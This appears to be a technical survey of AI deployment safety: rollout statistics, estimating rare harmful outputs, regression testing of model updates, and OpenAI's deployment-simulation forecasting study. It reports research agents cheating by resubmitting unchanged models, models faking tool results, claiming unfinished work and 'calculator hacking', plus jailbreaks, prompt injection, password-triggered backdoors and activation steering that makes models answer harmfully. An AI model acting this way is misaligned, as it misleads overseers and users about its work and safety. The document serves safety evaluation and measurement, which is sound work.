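The number of users affected before a failure is recognised is k/(s × r), where k is the number of sightings needed to recognise it, s is the share of conversations reviewed and r is the reviewers' recall. This number doesn't depend on how common the failure is, because a rarer failure takes longer to recognise but affects fewer users each day. It doesn't depend on the size of the release either, so a small release reduces it only if the developer reviews a larger share of the conversations.

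A model would have to do most of the reviewing, because few companies can pay people to read 100,000 conversations a day. If that model wrongly flags one good conversation in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day. By the time it has flagged ten real cases, it has also flagged about 1,250 harmless ones, and someone has to find the pattern among them.

The developer must also wait long enough before widening the release, because one day gives it only a 55% chance of spotting even a single case. A failure that depends on the season, such as bad advice about tax returns, may not occur during the rollout.

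### Arguments for and against learning through release

Supporters of gradual release argue that some things can be learned only by releasing a system. If users change their habits in response to it, as Vadlamani and colleagues expect, longer testing before release wouldn't reveal the effects of those changes. OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. Littlewood and Strigini are much more cautious, but they also wrote in 2011 that there are limits to what anyone can credibly claim about a system before it has been in operation.

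Their 1993 paper cites the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. Statistics from many copies in operation demonstrated this reliability. But a large outage on 15 January 1990 ended the record, so even long experience wasn't a guarantee.

Delaying a system's deployment can also do harm. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients. The same could be true of a chatbot that occasionally gives poor medical advice, if its users would otherwise get worse advice or none. Establishing that would require measuring how those users do without it.

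Some harms are unacceptable even once, so developers can't rely on release to reveal them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a system may handle many more inputs in use than it did in training, in which case training alone can't make a catastrophic behaviour rare enough. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make a similar point about evaluations, which usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed model may process billions a day.

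Gradual release doesn't solve this. Suppose a developer's system handles ten million conversations a day, and the developer wants no more than a 1% chance that a particular disaster happens in a year. The failure rate has to be below about 1 in 365 billion conversations. By the rule of three, establishing this would take about 1.1 trillion conversations without a disaster, or 300 years at full release.

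A supporter of gradual release can reply that this standard would rule out every release, since tests before release can't establish such a low rate either. Littlewood and Strigini agree that such tests can't. They say society can use such a system with limited confidence in its safety, decide not to use it, or set a less stringent requirement, at least at first. But they regard this as a political decision about acceptable risk, and they object when engineers overstate the technical evidence to avoid it. That seems right, and it means a developer shouldn't present a small rollout as proof that a catastrophic failure won't happen.

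Often the developer can make the harm reversible instead. If an agent can only mark records for deletion, and a backup keeps them for 30 days, a mistaken deletion becomes an ordinary failure that the company can undo, study and turn into a test. This doesn't work when the harm comes from information, such as instructions for a weapon, because the developer can't take it back from someone who has read it.

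For those cases, a developer can add a second system to check the first. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in 10,000 requests and a separate checker misses one dangerous reply in 100. The combined failure rate is one in a million only if the two fail independently. Butler and Finelli considered the same assumption for critical programs that separate teams write to back each other up, and concluded that experiments can't justify it at very high levels of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make the other fail. If the checker misses one in five of the dangerous replies that get past the model's own training, the combined rate is 1 in 50,000. The checker is still worth having, but the developer has to measure the two together.

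Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that define it, removes much of what makes gradual release safe. Anyone can download the weights and run a private copy, so the developer can't review the conversations or roll back a bad version. In the exposure formula, the share reviewed is close to zero. Users can also change the model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made unsafe versions of five models with published weights to measure how safe the originals were. They did this without retraining, by adding a fixed set of numbers to the models' internal activity as they ran. Someone else could use the same method to get harmful answers.

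One reply is that a developer can offer the model through its own servers for several months and publish the weights only if nothing serious happens. This would reveal many ordinary failures, but not what people do once they can alter the model. Another reply is that publication lets outsiders study a model more closely. Angell and colleagues' method, for example, needs access to the weights. Neither reply helps if a single misuse would be catastrophic, because the outsiders who find the problem can't withdraw the copies.

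### Extrapolating to failures too rare to sample

Neither testing nor gradual release can establish very low failure rates directly, so several researchers have tried to estimate them from smaller samples. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, note that a question which gets a safe answer today might get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. They define a question's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a certain behaviour. This probability is tiny for most questions, and much of the risk comes from the few for which it is highest.

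Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of questions increases. If p is the elicitation probability that only the top 1 in n questions reach, then −ln p shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, suppose a developer tests 1,000 questions, and the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 163,000 (−ln p = 12) and the top 0.1% at least 1 in 8,100 (−ln p = 9). The factor is 9/12, or 0.75. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 questions takes two more tenfold steps, which gives 9 × 0.75² ≈ 5.1, or a probability of about 1 in 160. So the developer should expect that among 100,000 questions, one will produce the harmful answer about once in 160 attempts, even though the developer saw nothing close to that in the test. The actual method fits a line through the ten highest values from the test.

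To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all designed to get instructions for making it. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the highest elicitation probability among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, or 86% when they used 900 questions to predict 90,000. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the questions instead of only the highest values, was less accurate and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

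In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because a model can calculate that in a single run, but real harmful answers come in many wordings. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether any question would produce a reply containing the keyword more than half the time.

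The method assumes that the test questions come from the same distribution as the questions users ask. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users change their behaviour, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. They never forecast beyond a thousandfold increase in the number of questions, so applying the method to billions of conversations means extrapolating well past the range anyone has checked.

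Wu and Hilton studied even rarer events, in which a model chose a particular word or word fragment as its next output with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, so few that plain sampling would probably miss the event. To find the true probabilities, they used tiny models with one to four layers and ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through them.

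The researchers tried two families of methods, importance sampling and what they call activation extrapolation. In importance sampling, they picked inputs that make the event more likely, then gave each occurrence less weight to correct for this. Activation extrapolation doesn't require finding an input that triggers the event. In its main version, they recorded the model's internal state just before it produced an output, and split that state into two parts. If the parts vary independently, the first part from any run can be combined with the second part from any other, so 65,536 real runs provide about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The researchers then counted how many of these would produce the event.

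Both families beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But it fails when the search finds no triggering input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a particular output is practically impossible, but estimating that output's probability is easy because the outputs behave like random numbers. A model that misbehaves only when given a secret password might be similarly hard to catch by searching.

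*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports problems with both families of methods. For the rarest events, searching the inputs often finds no trigger, so the estimate is zero. Activation extrapolation tends to give estimates that are too high, because the two parts of the internal state are uncorrelated but not independent. The paper instead breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. A one-in-a-million event could be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten, which a researcher can measure with a modest sample.

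Angell and colleagues worked with larger models and complete replies. They first asked five models 313 harmful questions without any tricks to get around the safety training. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the questions when it gave only its most likely answer. After 10,000 random attempts at each question, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A test that asks each question once can therefore make a model look much safer than it will be for users who keep trying.

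To avoid 10,000 attempts per question, they sampled from the unsafe version of the model and corrected for how much more often it fails. Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful reply once in five attempts, while the original gives it once in 50,000. The unsafe version gives the reply 10,000 times as often, so each appearance counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. In 500 attempts the reply should appear about 100 times, which counts as 0.01 failures. Dividing by 500 gives the original rate of 1 in 50,000. In 500 attempts with the original model, the reply would almost certainly not have appeared. On real questions, their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many attempts.

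They also had another model reword each question in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target model. When they asked Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful of the 25 rewordings. A regression test that stores only the original wording would therefore pass almost every time, even though users who phrase the question differently can still get harmful answers.

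Angell and colleagues then used estimates from 30% of the reworded questions to accurately predict the worst risk among the other 70%. But they divided the rewordings at random, so most of the 309 original questions probably had rewordings in both groups. The result shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but it is weaker evidence about new subjects. The models were also small, answered only single questions and didn't reason before answering, and the harm labels came from a fallible judge model.

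Jones and colleagues suggest using such forecasts during a rollout too. If the highest elicitation probabilities in live traffic are rising towards a dangerous level, the developer could stop widening the release before the first harmful answer. The developer would have to decide in advance which behaviour to measure and have a grader that recognises it, which is possible for weapon instructions but not for a type of failure nobody has thought of.

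## Experiments on whether regression suites catch faults in model updates

When a developer updates a model, some requests that used to work stop working. Researchers call each of these a negative flip. A positive flip is a request that the old version got wrong and the new one gets right. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of test cases given to both versions.

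Suppose a tester runs 1,000 requests through two versions of a chatbot:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 760 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 90 | 110 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, and the negative flip rate is 4%, or 40 of the 1,000 requests. Those 40 are 5% of the 800 requests that worked before the update. If a user relies on ten kinds of request that used to work, and each has an independent 5% chance of breaking, the user has a 40% chance of losing at least one.

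A suite built from production failures is poorly suited to catching negative flips, which happen on requests that the old version handled well. Most of those requests have never failed, so the suite doesn't include them. A team that wants to catch negative flips has to store some ordinary successes too. In the example, a random sample of 200 successful conversations would include about ten that the update broke. If an update broke only one in 1,000, the same sample would have an 18% chance of including any.

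Randomness also produces flips. A model that answers a request correctly 90% of the time has a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) of being right on one run and wrong on the next, even if nobody has changed it. The tester therefore has to run each case several times on both versions, or run the old version twice to see how many flips occur without an update.

Yan and colleagues studied negative flips in image classifiers in 2021. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026). Correct code fails this test if the reply adds a line of explanation. A programmer can copy out the code, but a program that runs the whole reply will crash. Ma and colleagues' toxicity experiment, also published in 2023, had a negative flip rate of almost 11%. Chishti and colleagues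 also cite a 2024 study by Echterhoff and colleagues, who found that language models can get worse on individual cases while their average improves.

### Updates to models that write code

Later experiments measured more than whether answers were correct. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of models that write Python. It used the public benchmarks HumanEval+, which has 164 algorithm puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 tasks that draw on 139 software libraries. Each model wrote ten solutions to every task.

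The researchers tested whether each solution was correct by running it on known inputs. They used standard tools that inspect code without running it to look for syntax errors, duplicated code, confusing names and missing imports (the lines that load a library). For tasks that both versions solved, the researchers also compared the solutions' speed and memory use.

Abbassi and colleagues looked at three kinds of update. The first was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They compared each of two open models with about seven billion parameters, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, with a popular variant fine-tuned on exercises in the programming language Kotlin. On the puzzles, the CodeLlama variant gave correct solutions 2 percentage points more often, but its syntax errors rose by 13 points. They suggest that the Kotlin examples disrupted the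 model's ability to write syntactically correct Python.

Merging combines the weights of several models. Merging CodeLlama with Llama 2, a general-purpose model, reduced correct solutions to the puzzles by 19 points. On BigCodeBench, syntax errors rose by 31 points, but correct solutions also rose, by 7 points. These can both happen if most of the new syntax errors were on tasks that the old model already failed. Merging a DeepSeek-Coder variant with other coding models increased correct solutions to the puzzles by 26 points.

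For new releases, the researchers compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Update | Benchmark | Correct solutions | Solutions with missing imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o | HumanEval+ | +4 | +11 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o | BigCodeBench | −12 | +52 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4o-mini | HumanEval+ | +3 | −11 |
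| GPT-4o to GPT-4o-mini | BigCodeBench | +11 | −28 |

A team that tested GPT-4o only on puzzles would have approved the update, but would probably have rejected it after using BigCodeBench. Missing imports contributed to the fall in correct solutions. A programmer can often fix a missing import by adding one line, so how much the regression matters depends on whether a person or a program receives the code.

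GPT-4o-mini's code also ran slower than GPT-4o's on 80% of the puzzles, which a suite that checks only for correct answers would have missed. Lin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RobuNFR*, found the reverse trade-off in a newer version of GPT-4o, which wrote faster code that was less often correct. They also found that asking for qualities such as speed or readability could lower the share of correct solutions by up to 39%, depending on the wording. A suite that stores only requests without these additions wouldn't show that drop.

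Abbassi and colleagues also tried replacing the tests with an LLM judge. They gave GPT-4o-mini the test cases and the solutions from CodeLlama and its Kotlin variant, and asked whether each solution was correct. The judge caught only 40% of the incorrect ones. It rejected one correct solution on the grounds that "grunt" and "prune" don't contain the letters "run". The variant scored 3 points lower than the original under the judge, but 2 points higher on the tests. So a weak judge can get the direction of a small change wrong even when it grades thousands of solutions.

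For correctness and for faults such as missing imports, *ReCatcher* reports only net changes. A gain of 4 points could mean that the new model solved 4% more tasks and broke none, or that it solved 20% more and broke 16%. The researchers published the generated code, so others could calculate the negative flip rates. The regression sizes are not typical of updates in general, since *ReCatcher* covers only one fine-tuned and one merged variant of each open model.

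Each benchmark task also has a complete description and a set of tests, whereas a programmer at work may ask for a vague change to a large existing program. The tasks were not failures from a deployed product. *ReCatcher* is good evidence that updates cause regressions and that different test sets give different results about them, but it doesn't measure how many regressions a suite of past failures would catch.

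### Tests by risk category, and silent updates

An overall score can also hide a fault that affects only one type of request. Suppose 50 of a suite's 1,000 cases concern billing. An update lowers the billing pass rate from 98% to 80% and raises the pass rate on the other 950 cases by two points. The overall score rises by one point, because the suite loses nine passes on billing but gains 19 elsewhere.

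Chishti and colleagues propose that companies building on somebody else's model should group their tests by risk and set a separate standard for each group. In their example, a coding assistant has to pass more than 95% of its database tests, follow the required format every time and produce no security violations. If a new model misses any of these standards, the company reviews the update before adopting it.

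In one manual experiment, researchers gave 25 prompts to seven Claude models through the web interface, three to five times each. The prompts covered authentication, checking users' input, and structured output that other programs read, such as JSON. The authentication and database code stayed stable, but the structured output varied more. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, Opus 4.5 wrapped the requested data in an extra layer of information, and Haiku 3.5 added explanations when the prompt had asked for code only. A person could work around most of these changes, but they could easily break a program that expects a fixed format.

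Chishti and colleagues conclude that testing by category can reveal regressions that overall scores miss. The billing example shows why that must sometimes be true, but their experiment is weak evidence for it because they report no overall or category scores. Some of their comparisons were also between small and large models, which a company would treat more as a change of product than an update. They also wrote the prompts themselves, to cover failures they expected.

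Chishti and colleagues may also have seen a silent update, in which the provider changes a hosted model without an announcement or a new version number. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Sonnet 4.5 gave stable results on both days. They take this as a sign of a change in Anthropic's infrastructure.

But chance could easily explain it. If a model writes unsafe code in 20% of runs, there is a 25% chance that three runs all pass one day and at least one of three fails the next. Chishti and colleagues saw identical prompts pass on one run and fail on another. To detect a silent update, a team needs to run a fixed set of prompts many times on a schedule, much as Li did to check whether a judge had changed. A rise from no failures in 100 runs to 20 in 100 would be hard to explain by chance.

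Even then, the team would know only that something had changed. Chishti and colleagues point out that an outsider usually can't tell whether the provider altered the model's weights, its safety rules or the servers it runs on.

A team normally runs its regression suite before deciding whether to release a new version. If the provider silently replaces the model behind the same address, users already have the new version when the suite runs. A nightly run then works as monitoring, with a delay of up to a day. The team can change its prompt or switch to a fallback model, as Chishti and colleagues suggest, but it has to test the fallback in advance. Providers could avoid much of this by keeping dated versions unchanged for a stated period, so customers can test the next version before they switch.

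### Choosing which tests to rerun

Running a whole suite after every change may cost too much, particularly for agents that take a long time on each task. *CASPER* describes running a few tests first and using the results to predict where the regressions are. The researchers tested this method on an agent that repairs software, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects.

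They first ran the old version on all 500 problems and recorded how the agent worked, for example how much of its time it spent testing and whether it kept editing the same file. An algorithm then formed groups of 5 to 19 problems on which the agent had behaved similarly and had mostly succeeded or mostly failed. They made four changes, two to the model and two to the agent's instructions:

| Change | Problems solved before | Problems solved after | Groups with more failures |
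|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New instructions for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for giving commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Both new models solved more problems overall but did worse on some groups. Results got worse on more than half of the groups after a seemingly minor change to the submission instructions, which renamed the command for handing in a finished repair and told the agent that it couldn't continue working afterwards. This supports Zhou's advice to rerun the suite when a prompt changes.

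To predict which groups of problems the new version handled worse, the researchers ran it on one to four problems from each group. They compared the agent's behaviour and results with the old version's, then ranked the groups by likely damage. They scored each ranking by how early the damaged groups appeared in it. With one problem per group, about a tenth of the suite, the rankings scored 8–34% better than a random order. With four problems per group, or 42–48% of the suite, they scored 37–46% better.

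Those savings are useful but modest, and random order is an easy baseline to beat. The researchers also tested the rankings on sets in which half of the groups had got worse. Only 7 of 52 groups got worse after the Claude update, so a developer would have to check more unaffected groups to find each affected one.

Some groups may also have gotten worse by chance. The researchers counted a group as worse if it had any additional failures. If the old version solved all ten problems in a group, and the agent solves each one 95% of the time, it has a 40% chance of failing at least one on the next run, even with no change to the model or prompt. Running the old version a second time would show how many groups get worse by chance.

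SWE-bench Verified is closer to real work than programming puzzles, because its problems come from people who used the software. But these problems were faults in the software projects, not failures of an AI agent that somebody then fixed. The method also needs detailed logs, and the researchers say they would have to choose new behavioural measures for other kinds of work. A team with a suite of production failures could use the method to decide which routine tests to run first. It should still run the tests for serious failures every time, because a prediction that a group is unaffected can be wrong.

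### Whether a repair works beyond the stored cases

None of these experiments measured whether repairing the stored cases also repairs similar cases that nobody stored. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) measured this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, but they used public benchmarks instead of production failures. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic.

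The researchers chose ten known failures, including deception, excessive agreement with users and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised ways to retrain small open models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, to reduce each failure. For each failure, the agents worked on three to five benchmarks at once and could see the scores but not the test questions. The researchers kept one more benchmark hidden, which tested the same failure with different material.

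One of the failures was prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions someone has planted in the text it is processing. In the hidden benchmark, the attack targeted an agent that uses tools. For all ten failures, the best-scoring method outperformed the original model on the hidden benchmark. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

In that second result, optimising for one benchmark was too narrow, even though the benchmarks averaged about 200 examples each. A single stored conversation is much narrower, which is a concern for teams that write one test per incident. The result supports writing variants of each failure and suggests that they should differ in more than a few words. In the jailbreak tests, for instance, one attack added a string of odd characters to a harmful request, another used role play and another reworded the request.

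Chen and colleagues defined each failure fairly narrowly. They treated lying under pressure from the situation and lying on instruction as separate mechanisms that may need separate repairs. Their hidden benchmark always tested the mechanism the agents had worked on. For two of the failures, it also came from the same source as one of the visible benchmarks, which made it an easier test. For power seeking, for example, it was a set of unseen games from a collection the agents had already worked on.

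The researchers added a harder test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new scenarios, talked to the retrained model for up to five turns and graded its behaviour. The retrained models did better than the originals on almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that a repair can work on cases beyond those used to make it, at least when those cases are numerous and varied.

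The repairs also made the retrained models worse at following precise instructions in all ten experiments, and in five of them the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Each fall was within the margin of error, but ten out of ten is unlikely to be chance, even though several experiments began with the same model. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but with only 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, their check could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A regression suite of the same size could miss similar damage from a repair.

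The researchers checked 1,601 methods for cheating and found 39 in which an agent had broken the rules. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to get another chance at a high score. One of these reruns reached the top three for its failure by luck. The same problem arises in ordinary suites when an engineer retries a failed release test until it passes.

A smaller experiment used a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 assembled about 2,400 training examples from simple templates and public datasets to retrain it. The retrained version scored 65% across the ten failures, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This suggests that such repairs aren't limited to small models. But Sonnet 5 had worked to improve results on the same kind of audit that produced the final score, so the result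 is weaker evidence about unfamiliar cases.

All of these experiments began with a failure that other people had already described and built tests for. A company that has just discovered a new failure may have one conversation and no benchmark. Chen and colleagues did not test how to get from a single incident to a varied set of cases. They list as future work a tool that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic evaluation.

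A company with a log of production failures could test both steps together. It could split all the incidents of one type in half, use one half to write tests and make a repair, and then run the old and repaired versions many times on the other half. Running both versions on a sample of conversations that had gone well would show how much the repair had broken.

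## A forecasting study comparing past-failure prompts with replayed conversations

Before releasing a new model, a developer can test it on requests that made earlier models misbehave, or on an ordinary sample of recent conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two approaches on models released in ChatGPT to find out which better predicts how often a new model will misbehave once people use it.

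### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

OpenAI calls its replay method deployment simulation. Suppose people are using GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.4 is waiting for release. The simulation then has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply.
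3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers settle on a grader for each kind of misbehaviour and count the replies it flags. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
5. After the release, they run the same graders on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

GPT-5.4 writes only one reply per conversation, and the earlier replies are still GPT-5.2's, so the simulation can't show whether GPT-5.4 would gradually lead a user somewhere GPT-5.2 wouldn't. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

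The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer. The researchers removed identifying details and included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, OpenAI's coding product Codex, and other companies' products built on the models, so a shop that runs its assistant on GPT-5.4 can't take its own failure rates from the results.

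The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate, extremism, help with violent crime and encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine included inventing tool results, claiming to have finished unfinished work, and promising to keep working in the background. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply.

The same graders produced the forecasts and the outcomes, so their mistakes partly cancel out. A grader that misses half of all hateful replies will miss about half in the simulation and about half after release, and the forecast can still look accurate. The study therefore measures how well replay predicts what the graders will flag, which may differ from what users experience.

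### Challenging Prompts

The rival method, Challenging Prompts, uses requests from real conversations that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI introduced this kind of test with ChatGPT agent because its recent models were passing an older set almost perfectly. It now publishes each new model's scores and uses them in launch decisions.

Challenging Prompts resembles a regression suite, since it consists of real failures that OpenAI stores and reruns on each new model. But Anthropic expects a pass rate of nearly 100% on a regression suite, while OpenAI chose these prompts to be hard and expects some bad answers. GPT-5.1, for example, answered 15.9% of the hate prompts unsafely.

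Bad forecasts from Challenging Prompts would show that a developer can't judge a release's safety from its score on stored failures. They wouldn't prove that stored failures are useless as regression tests, because developers don't build regression suites to estimate how common a fault will be among all users.

Only nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour had Challenging Prompts, and all nine involved harmful content. Predicting each of the nine across three updates (GPT-5 to 5.1, 5.1 to 5.2, and 5.2 to 5.4) gave 27 comparisons.

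### Predicting whether a failure will become more common

The easiest forecast to check is whether each kind of misbehaviour becomes more or less common. In 13 of the 27 comparisons, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts in seven. Across all 27 comparisons, replay was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

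An appendix to the study gives the numbers behind each comparison. These are the six large changes that Challenging Prompts missed:

| New model | Misbehaviour | Real rate per 100,000 replies | Replay, per 100,000 | Challenging Prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Extremism | 0.1 → 2.0 | 0.7 → 1.3 | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 → 19.7 | 26.1 → 14.3 | 1.8% → 4.1% |
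| GPT-5.2 | Extremism | 2.0 → 0.8 | 1.9 → 1.3 | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Sexual content | 53.0 → 88.7 | 56.2 → 37.8 | 6.6% → 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Extremism | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 → 15.9 | 26.2 → 15.9 | 2.1% → 2.9% |

Three of the six cases involve extremism. Every model answered all the extremism prompts safely, so their scores tied, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as a wrong prediction. Without the ties, replay is right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven of ten (recalculated from the appendix, not reported in the study). The remaining gap is two cases, both about violent wrongdoing. Across the full set of comparisons, again without ties, the two methods are almost even, at 17 of 24 for replay and 16 of 24 for Challenging Prompts.

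The ties still matter, because a set of old failures that every version passes can't reveal a change between versions. The real rate of extremist content rose more than fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 while the score stayed perfect. The prompts only began to catch failures with the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests for that model, says that GPT-5.5 answered 92.5% of the extremism prompts safely and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%. Those percentages would fit a set of only 53 prompts, of which GPT-5.5 failed four and GPT-5.6 Sol two.

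The results on non-violent wrongdoing, such as help with fraud, are more worrying for anyone who relies on stored failures. GPT-5.2 answered 7.7% of the past-failure prompts in this category unsafely and GPT-5.4 answered none unsafely, so a team looking only at those prompts might have thought the problem was solved. In real use, the rate of unsafe replies fell by about 14%, from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. Similarly, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, unsafe answers to past-failure prompts about sexual content involving minors fell by about 90%, while the rate in real use fell by less than 25%.

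Selection may be part of the explanation. A prompt enters the set because an earlier model failed on it, so the set reflects that model's weaknesses, and a later model can do better on these prompts without being much safer elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this effect in a jailbreak test. Two older models scored lower, which the company expected because the prompts were written to defeat earlier models.

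### Predicting how common each failure will be

Replay also estimates how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur. OpenAI reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so for a failure that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That sounds impressive, but some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and a forecaster gets a high correlation just by knowing which ones. The researchers therefore included a very simple competitor, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one did. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give this no-change forecast a median error of about 1.5 times and a correlation of 0.87. Replay's median error is also about 1.5 times, and its correlation is 0.88. (These,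 too, are recalculations.)

Scores on Challenging Prompts have to be converted into forecasts, because 5% unsafe answers on hard prompts doesn't mean 5% in ordinary use. For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers plotted the scores of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 against the models' real rates, both on logarithmic scales, and fitted a line. They then used the line to convert GPT-5.4's score into a predicted rate. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and the method did badly when GPT-5.4 passed everything. For non-violent wrongdoing, it forecast 0.7 per 100,000, compared with 12.0 from replay and a real rate of 11.4.

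Williams and colleagues had registered their hypotheses and forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Then they found two errors. They had calculated the Challenging Prompts forecasts wrongly, and had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both errors had favoured replay. The paper gives the results at all three stages:

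| Forecasts | Replay against no change | Replay against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | better on 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | better on 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes not yet seen | better on 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | better on 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | better on 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | better on 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The p-values are based on a score that gets worse the less likely a forecast made the actual number of failures. To compare replay with Challenging Prompts, the researchers took the difference in score for each of the nine kinds of misbehaviour and calculated how often replay would lead by at least as much as it did if chance decided which method each difference favoured. This happens in 24 of the 512 possible combinations, so the p-value is 24/512, or 0.047.

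That is weak evidence. The researchers say the final result isn't confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Their pre-release forecasts didn't beat Challenging Prompts by the usual standard of p below 0.05. Leaving extremism out of the final comparison raises its p-value to about 0.09.

Replay did not beat the no-change forecast at any stage, but the average depends heavily on a few common kinds of misbehaviour. Replay forecast 127 fabricated facts per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 322, and without that miss its average score would have been better than the no-change forecast's. It did very well on lying about tools, forecasting 198 per 100,000 when the real rate rose from 65 to 207.

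### The calculator that came back

The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do a calculation while acting as if it had searched for something. GPT-5.1 was the first model to do this. For GPT-5.4, replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the no-change forecast was 11.0, but the actual rate was 35.2. Replay predicted a large drop in a fault that became about three times as common.

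To find out what had gone wrong, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The model and the mix of users were the same, so any difference from its real rate had to come from the simulation. They found that the simulated environment caused most of the large errors, and with a perfect environment the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the cause was software that generated replies differently from the system behind ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed it.

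This is encouraging for replay, because repairing a simulation is easier than predicting what users will ask next. But it also applies to stored failures. If engineers had kept a calculator-hacking conversation as a regression test and run it in the same environment, the new model would probably have passed.

### How much monitoring data is worth

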